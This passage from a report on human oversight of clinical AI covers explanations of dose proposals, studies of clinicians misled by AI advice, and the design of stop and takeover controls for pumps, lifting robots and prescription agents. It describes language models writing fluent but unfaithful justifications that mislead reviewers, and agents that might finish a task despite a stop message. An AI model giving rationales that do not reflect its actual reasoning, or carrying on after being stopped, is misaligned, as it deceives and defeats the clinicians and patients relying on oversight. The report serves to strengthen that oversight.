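The nurse reads this aloud in the afternoon, when Mrs Ellis thinks most clearly, and waits for an answer after each question. Before mentioning a tablet, she asks what gets Mrs Ellis up, because "I need the toilet" would probably settle the matter. This version omits the doses and sensor counts, which would give Mrs Ellis more to remember without helping her choose. If Mrs Ellis still cannot weigh up the two tablets, her account of what wakes her is useful to whoever decides.

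Suppose she has also agreed that her daughter may know about her medicines. The daughter's message could be:

> Your mother has been getting up five or six times a night since Monday. The home's software has suggested raising the dose of her sleeping tablet tonight from 0.5 mg to 1 mg. This might help her sleep, but it makes a fall more likely. Nobody has agreed to it yet. Priya Shah, the nurse in charge, will talk to your mother and decide by 8.45 pm. Do you know what might be waking her? You can ring Priya on this number, or ask for a doctor to look at the decision.

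This version has no button to approve the dose, because the daughter in this example has no legal authority to decide and a button would suggest that she did. It includes a request for anything relevant she may know, such as that her mother always got up when her hip hurt. It also names a person she can argue with. The nurse can open a log of every time Mrs Ellis left her bed, but the daughter does not need it, and her mother might well not want her to have it.

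### Calculation, reason and evidence

If the nurse asks why the software recommends raising the dose, it could explain the model's calculation, such as "bed exits added 41 points to the score". It could give a reason for the action, such as that Mrs Ellis is less likely to fall in the dark if she sleeps through the night. Or it could show the nurse evidence for checking the proposal herself, such as the sensor times and the medicine chart.

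An explanation can describe the calculation correctly and still give a bad reason for the proposed action. Bed exits did raise the score, but it is not sensible to sedate a woman because she needs the toilet. *AI agents in Alzheimer's disease management* argues that clinicians need well-grounded explanations with the key clinical features, supporting evidence and plausible alternatives, but do not need to follow each computational step. The calculation is more useful to a developer investigating why the software proposes more sedation for every resident on water tablets.

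An explanation of the calculation can also sound sensible but be false. An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what produced the output, and many systems produce the output and the explanation in separate steps. In Mrs Ellis's home, a scoring model might propose the dose from her movements, and a language model might then write a justification from her care notes. If the notes mention that she shouted on Tuesday, the justification might be that she is distressed in the evenings. She did shout, but the scoring model would have proposed the same dose if she had not.

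Asking a single language model for both the answer and its reasons does not solve this. Such models learn to produce text that fits what came before it, so a model that has recommended 1 mg can write a convincing argument for 1 mg however it arrived at that dose. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* cautions that heatmaps and written rationales can make a system seem more interpretable than it is. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that explanations can be unfaithful to a model's reasoning and so of little help in checking it.

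A developer can test for this by deleting the note about shouting and running the software again. If the proposal does not change, the shouting probably did not cause it, although another entry could have had the same effect. It is safer to fill in the reasons from the data the scoring model used, with fixed wording, as the nurse's message does.

### Whether explanations expose wrong advice

Even a faithful explanation helps only if the reader notices what is wrong with it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this using some systematically biased models in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The Hospitalist reported that they viewed nine cases of acute respiratory failure and assessed each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic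 obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see only the predictions.

With an ordinary model and its explanations, clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than without AI. Biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the drop, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the study (2023). Yet the fault was visible in the explanations, which highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

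Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had already suggested a possible reason for this in *To Trust or to Think*. They argued that people rarely work through each explanation, but treat its presence as a sign that the system is competent. They tested three designs intended to make people think harder. In the first, participants answered before seeing the advice and could then revise their answer. In the second, they saw the advice only if they clicked a button, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it to appear.

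The 199 participants were online workers, not clinicians. They looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. The simulated AI picked out the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. On those questions, people working without AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time. People who immediately saw the advice and its explanation found it 8% of the time, and people who used one of the three thinking designs found it 27% of the time. So the designs prevented a little under half of the drop in accuracy caused by the bad advice.

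But accuracy over all the questions was almost the same, at 56% with immediate explanations and 57% with the thinking designs. These figures imply that the thinking designs lowered accuracy from roughly 72% to 67% when the AI was right. Accepting that loss to resist more bad advice would make sense for a sedative, where wrongly accepting an increase is usually worse than wrongly refusing one for a night, but not for every decision. People also tended to dislike the designs that best helped them resist bad advice.

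Newer experiments give only limited support for the idea that clinicians might use explanations better than online workers do, even though clinicians know far more about their patients than the workers know about carbohydrates. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 257 medical students in Wuhan chose drugs for 15 invented or examination-style patients each, making 3,855 decisions in total. For each patient, the students divided 100 points among five drugs, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. The advice was right 73% of the time, and half the students received explanations with it.

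Explanations raised the share of points on the correct drug by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 when the advice was wrong. At 73% accuracy, the average effect is a gain of about 3.3 points (0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9). If those effects stayed the same at other accuracy levels, explanations would do more harm than good only when the software was right less than 44% of the time. This calculation treats every mistake as equally serious. If the mistakes that explanations cause did more than about three and a half times as much harm as the ones they prevent, the average gain at 73% accuracy would disappear.

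When the advice was wrong, explanations lowered performance by 6.6 points if the software gave percentage probabilities for its top two drugs, compared with 3.1 points if it named a single drug. Competent students who were suitably unsure of themselves are the kind of people a care home would want checking a dose, but explanations of wrong advice lowered their performance the most, by 12.4 points.

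Khanna and colleagues blame language models' ability to write equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) similarly found, in a randomised trial of 111 medical students, that misleading explanations reduced accuracy, while correct ones gave no significant improvement over no explanation.

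More experienced doctors may do better, at least with some kinds of explanation. Spitzer and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans each. Some worked without AI, and the others saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

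Spitzer and colleagues credit the reasoning with helping radiologists judge the advice, but their figures on wrong advice fit that explanation less well. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time when they saw step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time when they saw only the diagnosis. Some of the gain probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it did not. The advantage over the bare answer remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, so the reasoning may have helped radiologists accept good advice.

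The ranked list was much more dangerous. When its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed that diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can look complete and discourage people from thinking of a sixth. There were few wrong diagnoses in the experiment, so the exact rates could easily change. Still, this is a reason to state in the nurse's message that nobody knows why Mrs Ellis gets up, and not to list likely causes.

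Visual explanations seem to add little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the areas that had influenced the model raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), heatmaps led to more false diagnoses than any other type of explanation. But the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites a study in which explanations improved clinicians' overall success at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones.

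### Asking for a judgement first

Some clinical evidence supports requiring people to commit to a view before they see advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which even physicians deferred more to the AI if they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. But Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions improved diagnosis when they came before doctors had a hypothesis and barely helped afterwards.

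People who form their own judgment before seeing advice can still be persuaded by it. The students in Khanna and colleagues' experiment all recorded their own view first, and bad explanations still swayed them. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in specialists. In that study, 46 physicians working in dermatology answered 16 questions each. After each answer, they saw the AI's answer with excerpts from textbooks and guidelines, rated whether each excerpt supported it, and could then change their own answer.

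The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the AI and how much from a second look. The researchers expected the session to take 20 to 30 minutes, or between one and two minutes per question, which is acceptable for a difficult diagnosis but far too long for a routine alert.

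When physicians had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no excerpt seemed to them to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the excerpts at random, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. The result is still a serious warning, because the excerpts were there so that physicians could check the AI's answer. An excerpt can be on the right topic without establishing the conclusion. For example, a guideline saying that lorazepam treats insomnia would look like support for raising Mrs Ellis's dose, but it has no bearing on whether she has insomnia.

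Evidence may work better if it prompts people to look at the patient again. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) asked 56 medical students and doctors to look for fluid around the lungs in 24 chest X-rays each. An AI gave an answer for each X-ray, and six of its answers were wrong. Half the participants could open a card with suggestions about where to look on the X-ray and what to look for, but no argument for the AI's answer.

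When the AI was wrong, people with the card looked back and forth between its answer and the X-ray an average of 8.5 times, compared with 6.0 for people without the card, and spent 0.86 seconds longer on the image. They rejected 56.5% of the wrong answers, compared with 51.2% without the card, but the study does not establish that the card caused this difference. The extra checking is encouraging, but people with the card still accepted over two-fifths of the wrong answers.

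Changing an explanation's layout may do little to make doctors more accurate. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared decision trees, flowcharts, tables and highlighted text by having 22 general practitioners diagnose 40 lung cases each. Flowcharts took longest, decision trees needed the least mental effort, and doctors trusted highlighted text most. No format made them significantly more accurate, though they were right at least 95% of the time on average, which left little room for improvement. Even so, the result shows that doctors' trust in a format is a poor guide to whether it helps them.

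### Explaining without persuading

Khanna and colleagues conclude that software should sometimes withhold its explanations, for example from the most competent doctors or when the model is unsure. They estimate that giving explanations selectively would be worth $2.59 billion a year, compared with $1.82 billion for giving them to everyone. But the estimate counts only diagnostic errors, so it leaves out the value of a patient understanding the treatment she agrees to, or of anyone being able to challenge it.

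Mrs Ellis cannot properly agree to a stronger tablet without knowing that it could make her fall, and her daughter cannot dispute the sensor count if the home never shows it to her. If staff had swapped two beds on Monday, the sensor would have been counting another resident's trips, but anyone who saw only "1 mg recommended" would have had no reason to ask about the beds. The undisclosed rules in Australia's home-care algorithm, which a later section covers, create this problem on a much larger scale. Some laws also give people a right to an explanation, whatever its effect on accuracy.

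Consenting to the higher dose or challenging it depends mainly on facts, so a designer can leave out a fluent argument for it without hiding anything Mrs Ellis or her daughter needs. Both should learn about the proposal, the data behind it, the risks and the alternatives before anyone raises the dose. Chanda and colleagues' results suggest that even factual material can mislead, so each item should be relevant to this resident and, where possible, something the reader can check.

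The home could show the nurse the facts before the proposed dose. The screen would first list the sensor times, the medicine changes and the last pain check. The dose would appear only after she had typed what she thinks is waking Mrs Ellis. This might take an extra minute, which is reasonable for one sedative proposal a week but not for the 30 false alerts a day in the South Australian camera pilot. A rushed nurse could still type "don't know" every time.

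Because the evidence on judging first is mixed, the home should try both orders on invented cases before choosing. Some proposals should be wrong, and some should come with reasons that do not fit. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a similar test, in which researchers shuffled the reasons given for insulin doses in ten cases without telling the doctors. The home should count the wrong increases that nurses stop and the right ones they refuse, and record how long they take to decide. If nurses approve a dose as readily with shuffled reasons as with real ones, they are probably not using the reasons to check it.

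## Building the means to stop, take over and resume

When a nurse refuses a stronger tablet for Mrs Ellis, the tablet has not been given yet and the usual dose is ready. It is harder to interrupt something already under way, such as a pump delivering a drug or a robot lifting someone out of bed. Staff have to stop it without causing a new injury, find out what it has done so far, and look after the person until the system can safely continue.

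### Changing a system for a while

Washing a resident can set off her bed alarm, so a care worker may switch it off first. If a colleague then calls the worker away, the resident could spend the night without an alarm.

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes the same problem with automatic brakes in trucks. The brakes can come on unnecessarily when a car joins the road just ahead, so some drivers switch the system off and occasionally forget to switch it back on. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the system for a preset time, with a signal when the system is working again. This is an *intervention*, in which a person changes what an automated system does for a limited time or in a single case, and the system then returns to normal.

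An emergency stop shuts the system down until someone restarts it. If restarting is slow or awkward, people avoid the button and let a bad process run, or they work around it, for example by unplugging a sensor. *Reconfiguration* changes the system permanently, and repeated interventions are a sign that it is needed. If staff suspend the bed alarm at eight every morning, the home should probably change the alarm's schedule. Herrmann wants people, not the software, to make the final decision on such changes.

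Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by how much planning they require, for continuous control and for decisions about individual cases. The table gives examples from care.

| Level | Continuous control | Case decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Interrupt or reject | A care worker suspends a bed alarm for 15 minutes | A doctor rejects a renewal until a blood test result arrives |
| 2. Take over or modify | An anaesthetist adjusts a drug by hand during a difficult part of an operation | A pharmacist cuts one patient's supply from 90 days to 30 |
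| 3. Change data, thresholds or rules | A diabetic woman raises her glucose target for two hours of exercise | An assessor corrects a record that wrongly lists a man's wife as able to lift him, and reruns his assessment |
| 4. Explore effects | A nurse tests a longer alarm delay on last month's sensor recordings | An assessor checks how the man's funding would change if he needed help at night |
| 5. Set rules for the future | Staff set the alarm to stay off on Saturday, when a resident's daughter will sleep in her room | A pharmacist sends every renewal of one drug to a doctor until its maker resolves a safety problem |
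| 6. Manage several processes | A nurse lowers a sedative while watching a second pump that controls blood pressure, which the sedative also affects | A pharmacist delays one prescription, knowing that this will postpone the patient's discharge and home care |

Herrmann derived the levels from a theory of how people plan their actions and did not test them. No product yet offers all of them, but they are still a useful checklist for buyers. For example, if a product has only an off switch and a settings menu for administrators, staff cannot correct an individual case.

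The levels rank interventions by how much effort they take, not by how dangerous they are. Stopping a drug pump takes one press but could kill the patient, whereas rerunning an old case takes some thought and harms nobody. Permission to intervene should therefore depend on the possible harm.

Exploring effects needs particular care. Herrmann imagines a plant operator who has a spare pump ready and ignores a warning that the current one is failing, to see whether the prediction comes true. A nurse can't test a fall alarm this way, but she can follow Herrmann's other suggestion and try a new threshold on old cases, checking that the software would still have given the warnings that proved correct. Temporary rules for future cases carry a different risk, because without an end date they become permanent changes that nobody approved.

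It also helps if the user can intervene in the part of the system that has failed. Herrmann divides the system into sensing, deciding and acting. If a glucose sensor reads too high, the user should be able to enter a finger-prick reading. If the reading is right but she is about to go running, she needs to change the target. If the insulin pump is delivering the wrong amount, neither change will help and she has to stop the pump.

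### From pressing stop to starting again

Suppose an intensive care patient has dangerously low blood pressure. A pump gives him noradrenaline, a drug that raises it, and software adjusts the rate using readings from a sensor in his artery. This is a *physiologic closed-loop* device, meaning its software responds to a measurement that its own actions change. *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), from the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recommends how to design such devices. Intervening in a closed-loop device involves six steps: detect the request, halt safely, show the current state, transfer control, record the change, and resume.

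When a nurse presses stop because the readings look wrong, the device should immediately confirm with a light and a sound that it has registered the request. Anyone at the bedside should be able to request a stop, but only trained staff should be able to set a new rate.

Noradrenaline wears off within minutes, so a halted device should stop making automatic adjustments but keep the pump running at the rate it was using before the readings became suspect. The button that does this should be labelled "Hold rate". The nurse also needs a separate control that stops the drug altogether, for example if it is leaking into the patient's arm.

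When a nurse takes over from a device, the FDA recommends that it show her how much drug the patient has had, his recent vital signs, why the device changed mode and how to fix the problem. The history matters because a closed-loop device can hide a patient's decline. If he is bleeding internally, the software may keep raising the dose, so his blood pressure stays normal and the pressure alarm never sounds. By the time the pump reaches its maximum rate and the nurse takes over, the patient is much sicker than his blood pressure suggests. The device should alert her if it stays at the maximum for longer than expected without reaching its target.

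Control should pass to the person taking over only when they accept it. Until then, the device should stay in its fallback state. The screen should make clear who is in charge. The FDA uses "fallback mode" for what a device does after detecting a fault, but a device also needs a fallback state for when someone stops it deliberately or a question goes unanswered.

When the device detects a fault itself, there may be nobody at the bedside. The FDA asks designers to consider users' reaction time, which they can turn into a simple test. The fallback state has to remain safe for longer than it takes to:

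detect the fault + alert someone + reach the patient + understand the screen + act

If these take 1, 1, 5, 1 and 1 minutes, the fallback state has to be safe for more than 9 minutes. If holding the rate is safe for only 5 minutes, a clearer screen cannot save enough time. The hospital needs a nurse closer by or a backup sensor that lets automatic control continue. Without either, it should not use the device on that ward.

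The device should record every change of mode, every intervention and everything the nurse enters, as the FDA recommends. Herrmann also wants staff to note why they intervened. Asking for the reason afterwards is better, because a compulsory comment box would delay the nurse in an emergency.

Herrmann's interventions end automatically, which suits a bed alarm that works the same way whatever happened during the wash, but not this pump, because the nurse may have given fluids or another drug that is still acting. The FDA recommends *entrance criteria*, the information a device must have before automatic control begins. For this pump, they could be a sensor reading that agrees with an arm-cuff measurement, a record of everything staff gave by hand, and the nurse's confirmation. If the nurse forgets to switch automatic control back on, the device should remind her but not restart it by itself.

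### Keeping the stop separate from the software

A stop button on a touchscreen does not work if the program that reads the screen has frozen. The stop control needs its own connection to whatever delivers the drug, moves the person or sends the prescription, and that connection should not depend on the same network or power supply as the touchscreen.

In a machine, the stop button can connect to a small separate circuit. The main software sends this circuit a signal every second, and if several signals in a row fail to arrive, the circuit puts the device into its fallback state. This detects a crash, but not bad decisions made by software that is still running. The circuit therefore also needs simple limits, such as a maximum dose per hour.

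A separate gateway can hold the login that a software agent (a program that carries out a series of tasks) uses to reach the pharmacy network. Pressing stop closes the gateway and cuts off the agent's access. A message telling the agent to stop is not enough, because the agent might finish the task before processing the message, or might misinterpret it.

Even an independent stop can cause harm if it only cuts the power. If a motor is holding a person in the air, cutting its power could drop them. Designers can prevent this with brakes that electricity holds open, so that they close when the power goes off.

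Users can sometimes stop a wearable robot by overpowering it. The draft revision of an ISO standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), defines a wearable robot as "low-power" if the user can overpower it. But a frail user may not be able to overpower a robot that a healthy engineer can. The draft also cautions that figures in some of the standards it draws on, including one based on how fast people move, may not apply to elderly people. Manufacturers should therefore test these robots with people as weak as the intended users.

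Manufacturers should test every independent stop with a weight in the sling or water in the pump, by crashing the main program and unplugging the power, because a test with everything working normally cannot show that the stop is independent.

### An insulin system that loses its sensor

If a teenage girl with type 1 diabetes is asleep and her glucose sensor comes loose, her automated insulin pump should sound an alarm and fall back to the steady background rate her clinician programmed. This follows an FDA example in which a device that loses its sensor continues treatment at a predetermined level.

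Giving no insulin is safe only for a short time, because within hours she could develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Holding the last automatic rate, as the noradrenaline pump did, could be even worse. If the sensor came loose after a large dinner, when the pump was delivering 3 units an hour, holding that rate for eight hours would give her 24 units, compared with 6.4 at a background rate of 0.8 units an hour. If her last reliable reading was low or falling fast, the pump should first suspend insulin for a short period that her clinician has set.

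If nobody answers the alarm, the pump should stay on the background rate, make the alarm louder and contact someone the family has chosen. The software that sets her dose should run on the pump or another device she carries, so that a lost internet connection does not affect the dose. A lost connection could still leave her parents without remote alerts, so their app should show "No reading since 1.10 am" instead of the last normal figure.

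Instructions can also conflict. The girl might suspend insulin on the pump before playing football just as her mother orders a dose by phone. The pump should keep insulin suspended, show each of them what the other has asked for, and hold the dose until they agree. The suspension still needs a time limit, since too little insulin is also dangerous. A less obvious problem arises when both enter the dose for the same lunch. Before giving the second dose, the pump should show the first, for example "4 units delivered six minutes ago".

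Resuming automatic control is risky if a pump user has injected insulin while it was off. Suppose she injects 4 units with a pen at eleven and starts a new sensor at midnight. Much of that insulin is still working at midnight, and software with no record of it may respond to a high reading by giving more. The FDA recommends that devices ask about such treatment before automatic control resumes. If nobody knows how much she injected, the pump should stay on the background rate until any injected insulin would have worn off.

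### A robot with a man in its sling

If a care worker presses stop while a robot is carrying a man in a sling from his bed to his wheelchair, the brakes should hold him where he is. He cannot hang there for long, because the sling presses on his body and he may be frightened. Lowering him automatically is safe only if there is still a bed or chair beneath him, so the care worker should be able to move him over one and lower him by hand, using a mechanism that works without power. A robot that supports someone who is walking should also hold firm until that person can sit down.

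If the worker has to hold down a button throughout the lift, the robot cannot continue without her. If she faints and lets go, it holds the man still and calls for help. If nobody comes, it should lower him without supervision only if its sensors confirm that there is a clear surface below and that his arms and legs are safe. Otherwise it should keep holding him and calling for help.

The robot should not need a network to complete a lift or lower him. If a wireless handset loses its signal, the robot should stop, and the worker should be able to use controls on the frame.

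When two people disagree, a stop from anyone should override an instruction to move. That includes a stop from the man being lifted, even if he has dementia. If he shouts "Down!" half a metre from the chair, the worker should stop and talk to him, but he can't stay in the air, so they have to choose between the chair and the bed. To avoid confusion between two workers, every handset should be able to stop him, but only one at a time should be able to move him. After a stop, the lift should restart only when someone has checked the sling and given a new command, not when the stop button is released.

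### A half-finished change of prescription

A woman's blood-pressure tablet, lisinopril, gives her a cough, so her doctor approves a change to losartan. A software agent has to cancel the old prescription, send the new one, update her record and tell her about the change. If someone stops the agent after the first step, she may run out of tablets. If the agent sends the new prescription first and stops before cancelling the old one, she may take both drugs, which can lower her blood pressure too far and harm her kidneys.

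In the safest design, the agent drafts all the changes and a separate program sends them together. If the pharmacy's system accepts only one message at a time, the designer has to choose the order. For this woman, a few days without treatment are probably less dangerous than taking both drugs, so the cancellation should go first. With an epilepsy drug, even a short gap might cause a seizure, so a different order may be safer.

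After someone stops the agent, the screen should list each step as done, not done or unknown. A step is unknown if the agent sent a message but received no confirmation. Cancelling a prescription in the record does not retrieve tablets that a pharmacist has already handed over, so somebody may need to phone the patient.

If nobody responds to the stopped case, her existing prescription should stay in force unless the agent has already cancelled it. If it has, the case should go to the duty pharmacist, with a deadline before her tablets run out. The agent should not finish the task just because nobody has objected, since someone stopped it for a reason.

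When the network comes back after a failure, the program should check what the pharmacy received before sending anything else. Each request needs a unique number so the pharmacy's system can discard duplicates. Approvals should also expire, because a change the doctor approved on Monday may be wrong by Thursday if a new blood test shows high potassium, which losartan can make worse.

Suppose the pharmacist sees that result and rejects the losartan at 2.05 pm. The doctor, whose screen still shows the case as it stood at 2 pm, approves it at 2.06. If the program acts on the latest click, the drug goes out. The program should instead tie each approval to the version of the case the person saw, hold the change, and show the doctor the pharmacist's reason.

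### What the technical standards cover

The FDA's guidance, issued in September 2023, is not binding, so a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law. The guidance relies heavily on IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for closed-loop devices. The current edition is the IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2007), as amended in 2013 and 2020. The second edition, the IEC's *Medical electrical equipment — Part 1-10*, is an early working-group draft.

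The standard includes clauses on fallback modes, alarms, usability and record-keeping. According to the catalogue summary of CENELEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2021), the European version of the latest amendment, a device must record at least its target, its output, the measurement it controls and any other patient readings it uses. For the noradrenaline pump, the first three are the target blood pressure, the pump rate and the measured blood pressure. An investigator could see from these what the software was trying to do, but perhaps not who intervened or when. The FDA's recommended log covers interventions by including changes of mode and users' inputs.

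The FDA advises that manufacturers who rely on an alert to reduce a risk should evaluate it as part of the alarm system. A small-text notice of the fallback mode should therefore count as a safety measure only if it passes the same tests as an alarm. Manufacturers should also check that users can carry out the tasks a fallback mode requires. The FDA recommends that clinical studies record what users do when faults occur, because errors in using automation are hard to predict.

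A component that works well alone may not be good enough for a closed loop. A nurse might notice an odd reading on a monitor and measure again, whereas a pump in a closed loop could act on it immediately. When manufacturers build an existing pump or monitor into a closed-loop device, the FDA recommends that they examine the component's recalls and reports of injuries and malfunctions, and address any problem that could affect the new device.

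The current standard for robots is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). It covers robots that fetch things, physically assist people or carry them. BSI's *A guide to the British Standard for personal care robots* explains that a robot that carries someone should check that the passenger is properly seated before it moves, and stop where the passenger can get off safely.

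The 2024 draft revision has separate clauses on stopping, braking, power failure, restarting, wireless controls and multiple control devices. It also covers manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes. But it drops the clauses on robots that carry people, sets no requirements for transporting people, and excludes robots that are medical devices. ISO registered the final draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, for formal approval in July 2025 and had not published the new edition by June 2026.

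A lifting robot could therefore fall partly or wholly outside the revised standard. Before buying one, a care home should ask which standard the manufacturer used to test the stop with a person in the sling, and see the results for a power failure mid-lift.

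## Staffing the override and checking that it works

A care worker may not use a lifting robot's stop button, even one that passes every test, if she doesn't know when to press it or if her manager told her off for stopping the last lift. Anyone who oversees an automated system needs the competence to recognise a bad output, information about the patient and the system, time to use that information, authority to change the decision, and protection from penalty for changing it. Duke Health's *Comment*, which summarises an article in npj Digital Medicine, similarly lists knowledge of the system, time, authority and a practical ability to intervene. It leaves out protection from penalty, which matters because a nurse who expects trouble for refusing an order may well follow it even if she is allowed to refuse.

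### How a recommendation becomes an order

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how Adam Hart, a nurse with 14 years' experience, was helping in the emergency department at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Nevada when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged possible sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs fast treatment. The protocol for a flag included intravenous fluids, and the charge nurse, who was running the shift, told Hart to start them.

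Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, so a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluid anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

The alert was only a recommendation, but the hospital's protocol required staff to follow it for every patient, so a nurse who disagreed with the software had to disobey a supervisor. Hart had the competence and the information to see the problem but no authority to change the treatment, so the outcome depended on a physician being within earshot. This is Hart's account, and nobody can know what the fluids would have done. The hospital would not discuss the case but said that AI supports its staff's judgement and does not replace it.

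Policy can also take up nurses' time even when they are free to disagree with an alert. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that roughly half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every one, which takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. Kaiser Permanente says decisions remain with its care teams, which can be true even if nurses cannot choose which alerts to evaluate.

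A hospital could write exceptions for dialysis and heart failure into its sepsis protocol and let any nurse hold the fluids for a few minutes while a named physician comes to assess the patient. The hold has to be short because delay is dangerous if the patient has sepsis. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends that institutions define who reviews an AI-assisted decision, when, with what information and authority, and how they record it. For the sepsis protocol, the hospital would need to know which physician will respond at any hour, including nights and weekends.

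### Counting the minutes

Suppose a pharmacist has to check 120 proposed dose changes a day, and a proper check takes four minutes. The checks would take 480 minutes, her whole eight-hour shift, leaving no time for lunch or patients. If one case in ten also needs a 15-minute phone call, the calls add another three hours.

A manager who allows a pharmacist two hours to review 120 cases has cut each check to one minute, whatever the written procedure requires. The pharmacist can keep up only by approving most cases without really checking them, but all 120 will be recorded as completed reviews.

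The service could employ a second pharmacist, or use advance limits to reduce the number of cases that need approval. If 90 of the 120 changes are small enough to go ahead within limits, the other 30 take the pharmacist two hours, plus about 45 minutes of calls. The service also needs a rule for days when the queue is longer than the pharmacist can handle. The extra cases should stay in their fallback state, and any urgent ones should go to someone else.

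Training cannot make up for a shortage of time. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (Xie, Liu and He, 2026) reviews research on digital systems in hospital nursing and concludes that nurses' digital skills helped them adapt but could not compensate for inadequate staffing, poor usability or unclear accountability. It also recommends measuring the different kinds of burden separately. If a hospital counts only the hours its new software saves on paperwork, it will miss the hours staff spend checking the software.

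### Whether the clinician should be the safeguard

In *Clinician in the loop* (BMJ, 2026), Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this arrangement shifts responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors. In their example, an endocrinologist examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the output could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. To override it, the doctor must document a justification and reassure the patient. If the tool was right, the override delays treatment of the patient's cancer and the doctor may be liable.

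The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that this relies on people who are already short of time and attention to catch errors in systems whose workings they cannot see. Price (2026) argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* that physicians are poorly prepared for this burden, and The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports that he wants policymakers to rely on them less. The Lancet article *Who's really in the loop?* calls human-in-the-loop oversight more "symbolic reassurance" than real protection.

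Some failures are also invisible to any one clinician. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an independent check of a sepsis model from the health software company Epic, covering 38,455 hospitalisations. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. A nurse who sees one alert at a time cannot work out either figure. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted the model before anyone evaluated it independently. Epic says that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes with the model, and that a newer version performs better.

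The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) wants oversight to begin long before a clinician sees an output. AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions* divides the human role into four loops:

- In the **design loop**, clinicians and patients help to build and refine the tool.
- In the **clinical loop**, someone at the point of care receives the output and accepts, changes or overrides it.
- In the **governance loop**, an institution decides which tools to use, where, and on what evidence.
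- In the **learning loop**, someone monitors the tool after launch, checks its accuracy and fairness, and takes responsibility when the model changes.

Hart was in the clinical loop, where he had minutes to act and a supervisor telling him to comply. A dialysis nurse in the design loop could have pointed out the danger of automatic fluids months earlier. A governance committee could have required local testing before the alert was allowed to trigger an order, and staff in the learning loop could have counted how often nurses objected. Each loop needs a named person in charge, or responsibility may be shared so widely that nobody takes it.

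AMIA also notes that people generally see software as lower risk when a clinician stands between it and the patient. If Toro-Tobon and colleagues are right, software should get that lower rating only if there is evidence that clinicians catch its errors.

AMIA still wants qualified people to make the final clinical choices, with good reason. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy professor at Berkeley, told Scientific American that models don't have access to much of what clinicians notice, such as how a patient walks or answers questions. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) give the example of discharge software that sends a patient home for physiotherapy although he cannot walk on level ground and lives up several flights of stairs. In a survey reported in EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, 99% of physicians said they should make the final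 decision, though they have a stake in the answer.

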